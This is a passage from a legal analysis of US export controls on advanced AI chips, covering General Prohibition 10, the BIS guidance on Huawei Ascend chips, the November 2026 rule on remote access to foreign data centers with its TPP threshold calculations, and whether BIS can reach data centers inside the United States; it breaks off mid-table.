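BIS can also restrict domestic use through the terms of a license. According to BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy*, the controls on end users and end uses rest on General Prohibition Five, which concerns those uses and users, and General Prohibition Nine, which concerns orders, terms and conditions. A company that receives chips under a license and ignores its conditions may therefore violate the EAR without making another shipment.

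The January 2026 rule on sales to China requires an exporter seeking the more favorable review to show that the recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register. A data center in Shenzhen can therefore own its chips lawfully and still face US limits on who logs in to them. The screening and access requirement appeared ten months before the general rule on remote access, but it applied only to chips sold under the January rule.

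A buyer two sales later may never have seen the license, but BIS does not have to rely on its terms. Each resale is a new transfer, and the seller has to determine whether it needs its own authorization. If an earlier holder sold the chips without a required license, the present holder can come under a different prohibition.

### General Prohibition 10

General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing with an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with the item. This includes using the item, as well as buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, lending or servicing it.

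General Prohibition 10 differs from an ordinary license requirement, which applies when someone ships a chip or changes its end use or end user. A data center operator in Kuala Lumpur who buys 64 smuggled H100s, knowing how they got there, violates the prohibition by running them, even if the chips stay in the same room and do the same work throughout.

Knowledge again includes awareness of a high probability. A company that buys the chips in good faith does not break this prohibition by switching them on. If it later receives convincing evidence that somebody smuggled them, it needs BIS's permission to keep running them. Its repair contractor and its lender are in the same position if they know the same facts.

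To apply General Prohibition 10, BIS must therefore connect a chip to a particular violation. Foreign manufacture or a past border crossing is not enough. For smuggled H100s, the violation might be an unlicensed shipment or a false statement about the customer. BIS has made a much broader claim about AI chips designed in China.

### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that using advanced Chinese AI chips could break US law. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors and said the list was not exhaustive. The warning covers any chip that meets the parameters of 3A090 and whose developer or producer is located in a D:5 country or Macau, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It also covers boards and servers.

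*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to all persons and companies, in the United States and abroad. A telecommunications company in Jakarta that installs Ascend servers for Indonesian customers may have bought nothing from an American supplier. Its use of the servers would violate General Prohibition 10 only if several conditions were met.

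The chips must be subject to the EAR. To show that they are, BIS relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule. Its argument is strong for current chips because leading Chinese foundries still have a lot of US-derived equipment.

Someone must also have violated the EAR earlier in the chip's history. BIS identifies three likely violations:

- A Chinese designer sent the production files to a foundry without a license.
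- The foundry sent the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller without a license.
- A company with a footnote 1 or footnote 4 designation on the Entity List took part without a license.

The third argument is the simplest to make against Huawei, which has been under the footnote 1 rule since 2020. Press reports in late 2024 traced some Ascend 910B processors to TSMC, which had supplied a customer nominally separate from Huawei. Against a less well-known Chinese designer, BIS would have to rely more on the first two arguments and on the date of production, because a company cannot violate a license requirement before it exists. Unlike BIS, the user in Jakarta cannot check the agency's records to see whether it issued a license.

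The wording of General Prohibition 10 raises another difficulty. As BIS quotes it, the prohibition concerns items subject to the EAR and "exported or to be exported". BIS elsewhere defines an export as beginning in the United States. In the guidance it uses the phrase "export from abroad", so it evidently thinks that a shipment from China to Indonesia qualifies. That phrase is harder to apply when a Chinese foundry makes a chip for a data center in the same province. BIS does not address this objection in the guidance.

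Finally, the Jakarta company must have knowledge of the violation. The published guidance helps BIS show this, because a company that has read it will find it hard to claim that it never considered the possibility. BIS advises users to ask their supplier whether a license covered both the transfer of the design to the foundry and the delivery of the chip. A supplier of Ascend servers is unlikely to have proof of such a license. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore treats the guidance as effectively requiring a license for any use of these chips.

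But the guidance does not decide a penalty case. BIS wrote its presumption about foundries into the regulations, but it published this one only as guidance, which can explain existing prohibitions but not create new ones. The evidence must still show that the chip is subject to the EAR, that a violation occurred and that the user knew enough about it. A company might defend itself with documents about the chip's production, if it could get them from China.

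BIS made one exception, which is that it will not take enforcement action against someone who obtains a chip solely to analyze or evaluate its technical capabilities, for instance by destructive testing. Running customers' AI models on the chip does not qualify.

### The change of wording and China's response

In the press release that accompanied the guidance, BIS first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a statement alerting industry to the risks of using them. The new wording was closer to the guidance, in which BIS says violations are likely but does not claim to have established one for every chip. The guidance still covers users abroad, however, and General Prohibition 10 contains no exception for purely domestic use.

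China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the guidance even after the change. On 21 May 2025 it said that any organization or person that carried out the US measures, or helped to do so, might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A bank in Singapore with a branch in Shanghai could therefore risk violating General Prohibition 10 if it finances a data center full of Ascend chips, and risk a claim in China if it refuses and gives the US guidance as its reason.

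BIS has not penalized a foreign company simply for running Ascend chips in its own country in any widely reported case. It may have issued private warnings or opened private investigations, but no well-known case has tested the broadest reading of the guidance. BIS lists fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges among the possible consequences. Losing export privileges is probably the most serious threat to a company in Jakarta, because it could cut off American servers, software and spare parts. The threat is much smaller for a Chinese company that is already on the Entity List and has organized its business around doing without American products.

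The guidance is therefore likely to have the most practical effect in third countries, on companies that buy from both the United States and China. These companies can avoid the legal question by not buying Ascend chips. BIS can influence their decision without proving a violation, which also makes it hard to tell how much of its legal claim would survive a challenge.

### Renting computing power before November 2026

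BIS claimed that using a Chinese chip in Indonesia could violate US law, but it still had no general rule against a Chinese company renting an American chip there. This was because of a series of advisory opinions, which BIS issues to answer companies' questions about how the EAR apply to particular facts.

The first opinion concerned cloud computing and grid computing, which combines many loosely connected machines. In October 2008, a company asked about customers who store data or run preset programs on a provider's computers. In its January reply, BIS (2009) treated providing computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any hardware, software or technology to the customer. This applied even though the computers themselves were subject to the EAR.

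In November 2014, BIS (2014) restated the earlier finding for an online store whose customers used software on the provider's servers without downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), this was the third opinion on cloud services, and the service stays outside the EAR only as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists source code, a software license key and controlled technology among the things the customer must not receive.

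Under the opinions, a company in Shenzhen could rent H100s in Johor without anyone exporting an H100 to China, because the chips stayed with the Malaysian provider, which continued to operate them. On this view, the rental was not a transfer (in-country) either, because the provider was still the end user and supplying computing power was still the end use.

The argument's weak point is that the chips used to provide the service were always subject to the EAR, even though BIS had said the service itself was not. BIS could accept that renting is not an export and still require a license to ship chips to a data center when the seller knows whom the data center will serve. It could also argue that a customer who trains a model on 500 chips for a year is the chips' end user in any ordinary sense. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions dealt with storage, set programs and online software, and did not cover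 long-term rental of this kind. Companies still relied on the opinions for AI chips, and for years BIS did not clearly tell them otherwise.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced US chips, and the National Law Review links this partly to new data centers that served customers in China. Some chips were probably also diverted to China, so import figures alone do not show how much of the growth came from renting.

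### The May 2025 guidance on cloud providers

On the same day as the Ascend guidance, BIS issued a policy statement on AI training. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, BIS warned companies that rent out computing capacity (infrastructure as a service) that "catch-all" controls may apply to chips shipped to them if the chips support training for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

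A catch-all control requires a license for items because of a dangerous use, even if they would not otherwise need one. BIS was referring to the controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A Chinese headquarters alone therefore did not trigger the license requirement. The exporter or provider also had to know, in the broad sense of the EAR, that the trained model would serve such a use or user. BIS warned that if a provider already had the chips, using them for such training could be a transfer (in-country). Crowell & Moring notes that BIS also pointed to limits on US persons who support such training, so an American engineer could need a license for the work even if no chip changed hands.

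If a shopping website in Hangzhou rented 2,000 H100s in Johor to train a customer service model, the statement gave BIS little basis for requiring a license. If the customer was instead a laboratory known to supply China's military intelligence services, the provider would have needed a license. Many cases would fall between these, because a general-purpose model can serve both kinds of user and the provider may know only what the customer tells it.

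BIS published due diligence advice at the same time. It suggested closer scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power nearly 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that exporters could add the suggested questions and assurances to their existing checks, and that a customer's unwillingness to answer may be a red flag. These checks could uncover a front company or a military customer, but they did not stop a provider from openly renting thousands of chips to a civilian company in China that could not have bought even one without a license.

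## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips abroad

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which makes certain data centers a restricted end use without declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies, meaning those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. If a data center already has its chips and then begins such a service, its owner or operator needs the license.

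The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to bring the protections for remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. BIS adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual because BIS normally writes the EAR itself. WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

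### Covered items and license review

Section 744.24 applies to chips under entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and to computers under 4A090. It also applies to the related .z entries, which are for products that BIS classifies by another feature, such as encryption, but that reach the performance of a 3A090 or 4A090 item. The section also covers associated software and technology. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the technical parameters, so a chip that was too slow for 3A090 before the rule remains outside that entry.

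The usual allowance for US parts in foreign products does not apply. A German company could normally sell Norway a storage system outside the EAR if US-made AI chips accounted for 20 percent of its value, because the limit is 25 percent. It cannot rely on that limit if it knows the system will go into a data center that serves restricted companies above the threshold. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) compares this to the "see-through" rule for weapons parts, which stay under State Department control after a manufacturer builds them into something else.

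No license exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) interprets this as openness to granting licenses, but notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider. An operator therefore cannot tell in advance whether a civilian customer, a short contract or close monitoring would help its application.

### Counting to 12,000,000

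The threshold is access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. For H100s, the sum is:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

A data center can therefore give restricted companies access to 757 H100s without reaching the threshold, but a 758th would exceed it. The number is lower for faster chips. The table uses the National Law Review's approximate TPP figures for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips under the threshold | Fewest chips over it |
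|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 (11,984,824) | 758 (12,000,656) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 (11,986,587) | 574 (12,007,506) |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 (11,988,000) | 334 (12,024,000) |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 (11,988,000) | 223 (12,042,000) |

Operators usually buy these chips in servers of eight or racks of 72, so in practice the limit is 94 H100 servers, four B200 racks or three B300 racks. A fourth B300 rack would bring the total to 15,552,000 TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, but that figure applied to shipments, whereas the new threshold applies to access. The definition of aggregate TPP does not include time, so the limit for individual H100s is 757 whether a customer uses them for an afternoon or leases them for five years.

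Splitting the chips between two buildings helps only if the buildings are not "linked data centers". BIS defines these as facilities connected by networking infrastructure so that they can "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The connection can be digital, so the facilities do not need a dedicated cable.

Suppose a customer in Shenzhen rents 758 H100s from a Malaysian provider, with 379 in Johor and 379 in Penang. Each site supplies 6,000,328 TPP. If the provider runs the two sites as one pool, the total of 12,000,656 exceeds the threshold. If it runs them separately, both are well below it. The result is the same for 334 B200s, with 167 at each site (6,012,000 TPP each), and for 223 B300s, with 112 at one site (6,048,000) and 111 at the other (5,994,000).

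Separation would hinder a customer that wants to train one large model on all the chips, because the chips must work together. A customer that only answers users' requests with a finished model would be affected much less, because each request can go to either site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

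The count is less clear when a site has several customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s there, none has access to 758 alone, but together they have access to 900. BIS refers to access for "companies" in the plural, and WilmerHale describes the count as the access that all covered companies receive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) treats the point as unresolved. Until BIS clarifies this, adding the customers' chips together is safer.

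### Service through other companies

Section 744.24 applies to computing power that a data center supplies "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the preamble that "for" includes service to an unrestricted customer that is training AI models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one.

For instance, a software firm in Singapore might rent 1,000 H100s in Johor and train a model on them under contract for a carmaker in Shanghai. The carmaker has no account with the data center and may not know where it is. The data center's operator is still providing 15,832,000 TPP for a restricted company, and it needs a license if it knows about the contract.

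The phrase "providing SI models to" could cover much more. Suppose a French AI company rents 10,000 H100s in Sweden and sells access to its chatbot to thousands of businesses, including the German subsidiary of a Chinese appliance maker. The French company is then providing a model to a restricted company. If BIS counts all the chips that run the chatbot, the Swedish data center is far over the threshold. If it counts only the share that handles the subsidiary's requests, the total might be less than one chip. The second method better fits the rule's purpose, which is to keep "significant volumes" of computing power from restricted companies, but BIS does not say how to divide up a shared service.

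BIS also excluded one type of use. No license is needed if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests commercial products, services or content. BIS's reason is that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping site could use 2,000 H100s in Malaysia without a license to choose which shoes to show each visitor. BIS still requires a report with the name of the restricted company, the aggregate TPP and the due diligence performed.

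The exclusion is narrow because the tool must be designed and used only for this purpose. The shopping site's system no longer qualifies if it also writes product descriptions or includes a model that can write them. Many companies are adding generative models to their recommendation systems, so the exclusion may cover fewer of these systems each year.

### When a data center changes its use

The most far-reaching part of the rule covers chips that are already in place. Suppose a company in Oslo lawfully bought 4,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Norwegian customers, and needed no US license to do so. In March 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. It needs a license from BIS before the service begins, even though it would not move or sell any chips and its own staff would still run them.

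BIS reaches this result through the definition of a transfer (in-country). WilmerHale quotes BIS as treating a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as such a transfer. The chips in Oslo are subject to the EAR, and their end use changes when the data center begins to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a restricted company. That change is a transfer that requires a license under section 744.24.

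This goes further than BIS's older controls on changes of use. When a company in Guangzhou turns payroll processors into a supercomputer, it uses the hardware differently. The data center in Oslo rents out computing power before and after the change, and only its customers differ. Under BIS's earlier advisory opinions on cloud services, the provider could say that its end use had not changed. To address this, BIS has defined the restricted end use according to the data center's customers. Taking on the Shenzhen customer is plainly a change of end use if BIS may define the term this way. Otherwise, the clause regulates a service, and its legal basis is much weaker.

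The clause applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. A company that bought the Oslo data center from a bankrupt owner would need the same license, even if it had never dealt with Nvidia or an American distributor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule puts the duty on the data center's owner or operator, or on another party making the transfer, but does not specify which of them must apply if a bank owns the servers and a cloud company runs them. The cloud company is the more natural applicant because it chooses the customers, but the bank may also be liable if it knows about the service and continues to finance the hardware.

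A data center's status under the rule can also change even if it signs no new customers. The table applies the rule to some changes that could happen in Oslo.

| Change | TPP for restricted companies before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen customer increases its rental from 700 to 800 H100s | 11,082,400 | 12,665,600 |
| The operator replaces a Shenzhen customer's 400 H100s with 400 B200s | 6,332,800 | 14,400,000 |
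| The operator links two sites, each of which supplies 500 H100s to the same Shenzhen customer | 7,916,000 at each site | 15,832,000 |
| A Chinese group buys a Norwegian customer that rents 1,000 H100s | 0 | 15,832,000 |
| A Paris customer that rents 1,000 H100s starts training a model for a company in Beijing | 0 | 15,832,000 |

The operator controls the first three changes and can apply for a license beforehand. The replacement also requires a delivery of B200s, and their seller would need a license if it knew about the Shenzhen customer. Somebody else decides the other two changes. The Norwegian customer might not announce that it has been sold until the day the sale closes, when the operator is already providing 1,000 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent. The operator could argue that it made no transfer because it did nothing. But under BIS's wording the test is whether the end use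 changed, so the operator would be safer if it cut the customer back to 757 chips until it had a license.

Many existing contracts would not allow that. An operator that promised 1,000 chips for three years may have no right to reduce the number because a customer has a new owner, or even to learn who that owner is. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that operators may need to amend their contracts so that they can see who benefits from the computing power, and that customers may in turn have to amend contracts with their own customers.

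The license requirement still depends on what the operator knows. An operator nearly always knows how many chips a direct customer rents, but it may not know that the Paris customer is working for a company in Beijing. It counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that this is so, for example because the customer announced the project in a press release. An operator that asked sensible questions and received a convincing false answer would have a good defense.

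Law firms differ on whether the original seller must keep monitoring how the chips are used. Most say the duty to get a license falls on the party that makes the transfer, which would be the operator in Oslo. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a continuing duty to monitor, which may arise when a party later learns that a data center has begun to serve a prohibited customer. Even if the seller has no duty to look for changes, General Prohibition 10 bars it from servicing or repairing the chips if it knows that the operator changed their use without a required license.

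BIS has few direct ways to detect a change that leaves no shipping record. Its main threat against foreign operators is the loss of future supplies. BIS mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions in the rule for those involved in evasion. An operator that expects to replace its H100s within a few years has good reason to take that threat seriously, but one that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to.

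### What a seller must ask and tell

In Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), BIS expects the seller to obtain, and be able to produce, information about the checks that the data center makes on its customers. The checks have to cover whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

This inquiry is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore company in which a Chinese investor has a 30 percent stake may well have its ultimate parent in Singapore. The data center should still find out about the stake, because it could be a sign that the Chinese investor controls the company. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Holland & Knight thinks the note implies that who counts as the ultimate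 parent depends on control as well as ownership.

If the data center cannot or will not answer, the seller has to treat this as a red flag and is presumed to know about a restricted use unless it resolves the problem before going ahead. For example, a distributor in Hamburg might have an order for 1,000 H100s from a data center in Warsaw, which says that confidentiality clauses prevent it from discussing its customers. Before the rule, the distributor might have argued that it had asked and found no evidence that any of them was Chinese. Now it needs either a license or enough information to overcome the presumption. The data center might offer a breakdown of its customers by ownership without naming them, but BIS has not said whether this would be sufficient.

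The seller also has to give the recipient a notice if it ships covered items without a license on or after 19 November 2026. As Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* describes it, the notice has to contain three points:

- The recipient needs BIS authorization before it uses the items in a data center to supply restricted companies with computing power above the threshold.
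- The party that makes the change, for example the data center operator, has to obtain the authorization.
- That party has to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, which is in Supplement No. 3 to part 732.

The seller must keep a record of the notice, and a recipient that resells the chips without a license must give the next buyer a notice too. Over time, most new chips should come with a paper trail that makes it hard for an operator to claim it had never heard of the rule. Chips delivered before 19 November 2026 have no such trail, but the change-of-use clause still applies to them because BIS has not made it conditional on a notice.

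BIS can also inform a company by letter that it needs a license for specified items because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up in a restricted data center. BIS can use such a letter when a buyer is suspicious but its known customers are all below the threshold. WilmerHale reports that the earlier rules continue to apply to goods already on their way when BIS published the rule, if the shipment is complete within 30 days.

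### Services that began before the rule

BIS requires data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers when the rule came into force to obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that operators must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it.

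It is unclear what the license would permit. If a Malaysian provider has rented 2,000 H100s to the same Shenzhen customer since 2025 and changes nothing, it makes no export or reexport, and the end use does not change between 18 and 20 November. On an ordinary reading, there is no transfer (in-country) for BIS to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition these licenses would provide relief from.

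The threatened penalty fits this reading. BIS says that a provider who continues after 17 February may lose access to future exports, but it does not say that the provider commits a violation on that day. BIS can cut off that access through the Entity List or a letter to suppliers, without proving an earlier violation. The deadline may therefore work more as a condition for buying the next generation of chips than as a ban on using the current ones. The provider would still need a license in the ordinary way to expand the service or buy more chips for it.

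BIS also leaves "significant volume" undefined in this provision. WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12,000,000 threshold, as it does elsewhere in the rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* says it is also unclear what happens to a data center that applies in time but gets no answer. A cautious provider would have to apply at once and be ready to reduce the service to 757 H100s or the equivalent if BIS has not decided by the deadline.

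### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

BIS also added a license requirement that does not depend on customers. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has generally needed a license to send covered chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. This applies to a university in Bangkok buying eight H100s as well as to a large data center. BIS cites the risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries.

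BIS also reviews these applications case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig, the agency considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A buyer in Bangkok with a clean record can therefore have a harder time getting chips because of shortcomings in its government's controls.

The seller does not need a license if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but it must file monthly reports with BIS on the items, their TPP, the parties and the destination. This exclusion favors American cloud companies over local ones. If an American company and a Malaysian company built identical data centers in Johor to serve the same Malaysian customers, the Malaysian company would have to wait for a license for each delivery, while the American company's supplier would only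 have to file reports.

The exclusion does not cover section 744.24. If the American company supplies 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese customer, it needs a license, as its neighbor does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also mentions recent comments by the president about possible limits on data centers that US companies operate abroad, but it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

Accounts of how the rule treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differ. Holland & Knight reports that the rule imposes a new license requirement for covered chips going to the UAE, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* describes the rule as preserving the favorable treatment that the UAE received in July 2026, when BIS amended its country groups. It says that most shipments to the UAE need a license, that BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval,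 and that no license is needed if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on an approved list in Supplement No. 8 to part 740.

In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names only the five countries as subject to the new requirement based on diversion risk. The UAE provision is therefore separate, and the two accounts may describe the same text. If the July amendments moved the UAE out of a group that already needed a license, BIS would have needed a new provision to keep a requirement in place, and that provision would not necessarily be stricter than the old one. In either case, approval for the UAE does not override section 744.24. An approved company in Abu Dhabi still needs a license to supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a Chinese customer.

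### BIS's claim about the 2023 rule

BIS also made a claim about past sales under section 744.23, the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company. In the November preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says this control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments in which the restricted company is the consignee or end user. BIS says it also covers chips that a restricted company buys indirectly, and chips in a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user. BIS considers a company the primary user if it uses more than 50 percent of total compute.

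Two tests therefore apply to the same rental. The older control depends on the customer's share of the data center, and section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power. The table shows how they apply to H100s rented to one restricted company.

| Chips in the data center | Chips rented to the company | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | 744.23, as BIS reads it | 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
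| 500 | 300 | 60% | 4,749,600 | Applies | Does not apply |
| 1,500 | 700 | 47% | 11,082,400 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 67% | 15,832,000 | Applies | Applies |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 15,832,000 | Does not apply | Applies |

A customer with 300 chips in a small data center could face a stricter review than a customer with 1,000 in a large one, because BIS generally applied a presumption of denial under section 744.23 in early 2025, and section 744.24 has no equivalent.

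The wording gives BIS's reading some support. "For" is broader than "to", since a person can buy something for somebody who never takes possession of it. The argument is most convincing if a Malaysian company agreed to rent a whole data center to one Chinese customer before it ordered the chips. In that case the company bought the chips to meet that customer's needs, and a seller that knew of the contract knew whom they were for. The argument is much weaker if the Chinese customer signed up a year after the chips were delivered.

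Lawyers question BIS's claim because the 2023 text did not expressly mention rentals, and the National Law Review expects the claim to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. BIS's May 2025 warning to cloud providers also counts against its reading. If section 744.23 already covered any Chinese customer that used most of a data center, many of those providers had a simpler and more urgent problem than the one BIS warned them about, but BIS did not clearly tell them so.

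An earlier clarification by BIS is harder to interpret. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, BIS explained that the license requirement for restricted companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule and that it would keep enforcing the requirement. But BIS also said that genuine data center operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using the chips they had, which could have reassured an operator with a large Chinese customer.

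US courts are wary of penalties that rest on an agency's new interpretation of an old rule. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Labor Department's reading of its own regulation, partly because that reading would have imposed heavy liability for conduct the department had long not acted against. A data center supplier could make a similar argument. BIS would answer that the regulation always included the words "for an entity", so the supplier had notice.

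BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, which normally reduces the penalty. For example, a provider that has rented 80 percent of its chips to a Chinese customer since 2024 needs a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. To apply, it would probably have to describe the arrangement, which BIS says was already unlawful if the supplier knew what the chips were for. If it does not apply, it risks losing its future supplies. The limitation period for export violations is generally five years, so BIS can still pursue the earliest sales under the 2023 rule.

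### Statutory authority, comments and possible challenges

The other main objection is that ECRA may not give BIS the power to restrict remote access. WilmerHale reads the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because it regulates a service that non-US companies provide as well as the export of chips. The firm points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to remote access through cloud services. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026. The bill has not become law.

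BIS's support for the bill suggests that the agency saw some legal risk in acting without it, but agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, so this does not show that existing law is insufficient. BIS also has a reasonable argument that it is regulating chips and not the service. It requires a license when somebody ships a chip or changes its end use, as it has long done for nuclear and missile uses. This argument is strongest for new sales. It is weaker for a provider in Oslo whose chips do the same work for a different customer, and weakest for the 90-day requirement, which can apply even if neither the chips nor their use changes.

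The rule is also harder to challenge in court because Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge agency rules. A company would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, or wait to raise its objections until BIS brings a penalty case against it.

Foreign governments also have reason to respond carefully. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions would extend the dispute well beyond data centers, because Malaysia and Thailand export large quantities of electronics to the United States.

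BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments and is accepting them for 60 days after publication. Some firms give the closing date as 18 January 2027 and others as 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power key issues for comment. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* suggests that companies also ask about the review of applications and the details of the exclusion for recommender systems. BIS can amend the rule in response but has not suspended it, and the deadline for existing services falls less than a month after the comment period ends.

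## What export law reaches inside the United States

An H100 in a Virginia data center is subject to the EAR, but its owner can normally run it for any customer without a license, because running it there is not an export, reexport or transfer (in-country). Section 744.24 also applies only to those three events, so it does not cover a data center in the United States, whoever its customers are.

Most of the other wording from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is consistent with this. The National Law Review points out that Note 3 to section 744.24 refers to a "foreign data center" and the preamble to "data centers outside of the United States". The BIS press release describes the target as remote computing through data centers "in third countries". The preamble's phrase "wherever located" does not add a fourth kind of event to the rule.

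The older requirement for restricted companies has the same limit. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* describes it as covering "all destinations outside the United States". Even under BIS's broad reading of which chips are "for an entity", a Chinese company could be the main user of a Virginia data center without triggering the requirement.

### Whether BIS could change this by regulation

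Congress wrote the limit into ECRA, so BIS cannot remove it by changing its own definitions. Under 50 USC 4801, an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user "within the same foreign country". An export includes sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Neither definition covers hardware that stays in the United States.

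Section 4812 gives the president two powers, which the Commerce Department exercises through BIS:

- to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction, whoever makes them; and
- to control what US persons do, anywhere in the world, in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, a few related projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

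Neither power covers an ordinary commercial customer's use of a chip in Virginia. Section 4813 lists the means the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a BIS notice about a different rule, summarizes them. BIS can list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, restrict shipments to them, and take "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA" that the law does not otherwise prohibit.

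BIS would probably base a domestic rule on that last clause. It could argue that a ban on shipping H100s to Shenzhen achieves little if a Shenzhen company can rent the same chips in Virginia, so a limit on renting is necessary to make the ban work. Cremean gives this argument some support. She writes that policymakers deliberately drafted ECRA broadly to allow expansive agency interpretation, and that courts tend to uphold agency decisions on exports. But the clause provides means for carrying out the statute's powers, which concern exports, reexports, foreign transfers and a short list of dangerous activities. If the clause also let BIS regulate commercial use in Virginia, the word "foreign" in the definition of an in-country transfer would have no effect.

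BIS could instead call the rental itself an export. ECRA's definition of an export starts with "includes", so its two examples may not be exhaustive. In both, however, either the item or knowledge about it passes to a foreign country or a foreign person. The customer in Shenzhen receives only the results of calculations, not the chip or the technology behind it. BIS can withdraw its advisory opinions on cloud computing, but it would then have to defend a meaning of "export" that it has rejected since 2009. That meaning would also be hard to confine to AI chips. If letting someone use a distant computer counts as exporting it, a web server in Virginia is exported whenever a Canadian fills in a form on it.

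BIS has a weaker case for controlling a chip's use in Virginia than in Oslo, because ECRA expressly covers a change of end use inside a foreign country.

Export law has some indirect influence on domestic use. An American cloud company that wants a license to send B200s to Malaysia might have to accept conditions on how it screens its customers, and BIS could try to extend those conditions to the company's data centers in Virginia. The company could refuse and do without the license. Whether BIS may attach a condition so far removed from the shipment is untested. A company with no foreign data centers would have little reason to accept one.

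### A Chinese customer in a Virginia data center

Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen rents 5,000 H100s from an American provider in Virginia to train a language model. The chips together have a TPP of 79,160,000, more than six times the threshold in section 744.24. The table compares this rental with an identical one in Oslo.

| Event | Data center in Oslo | Data center in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
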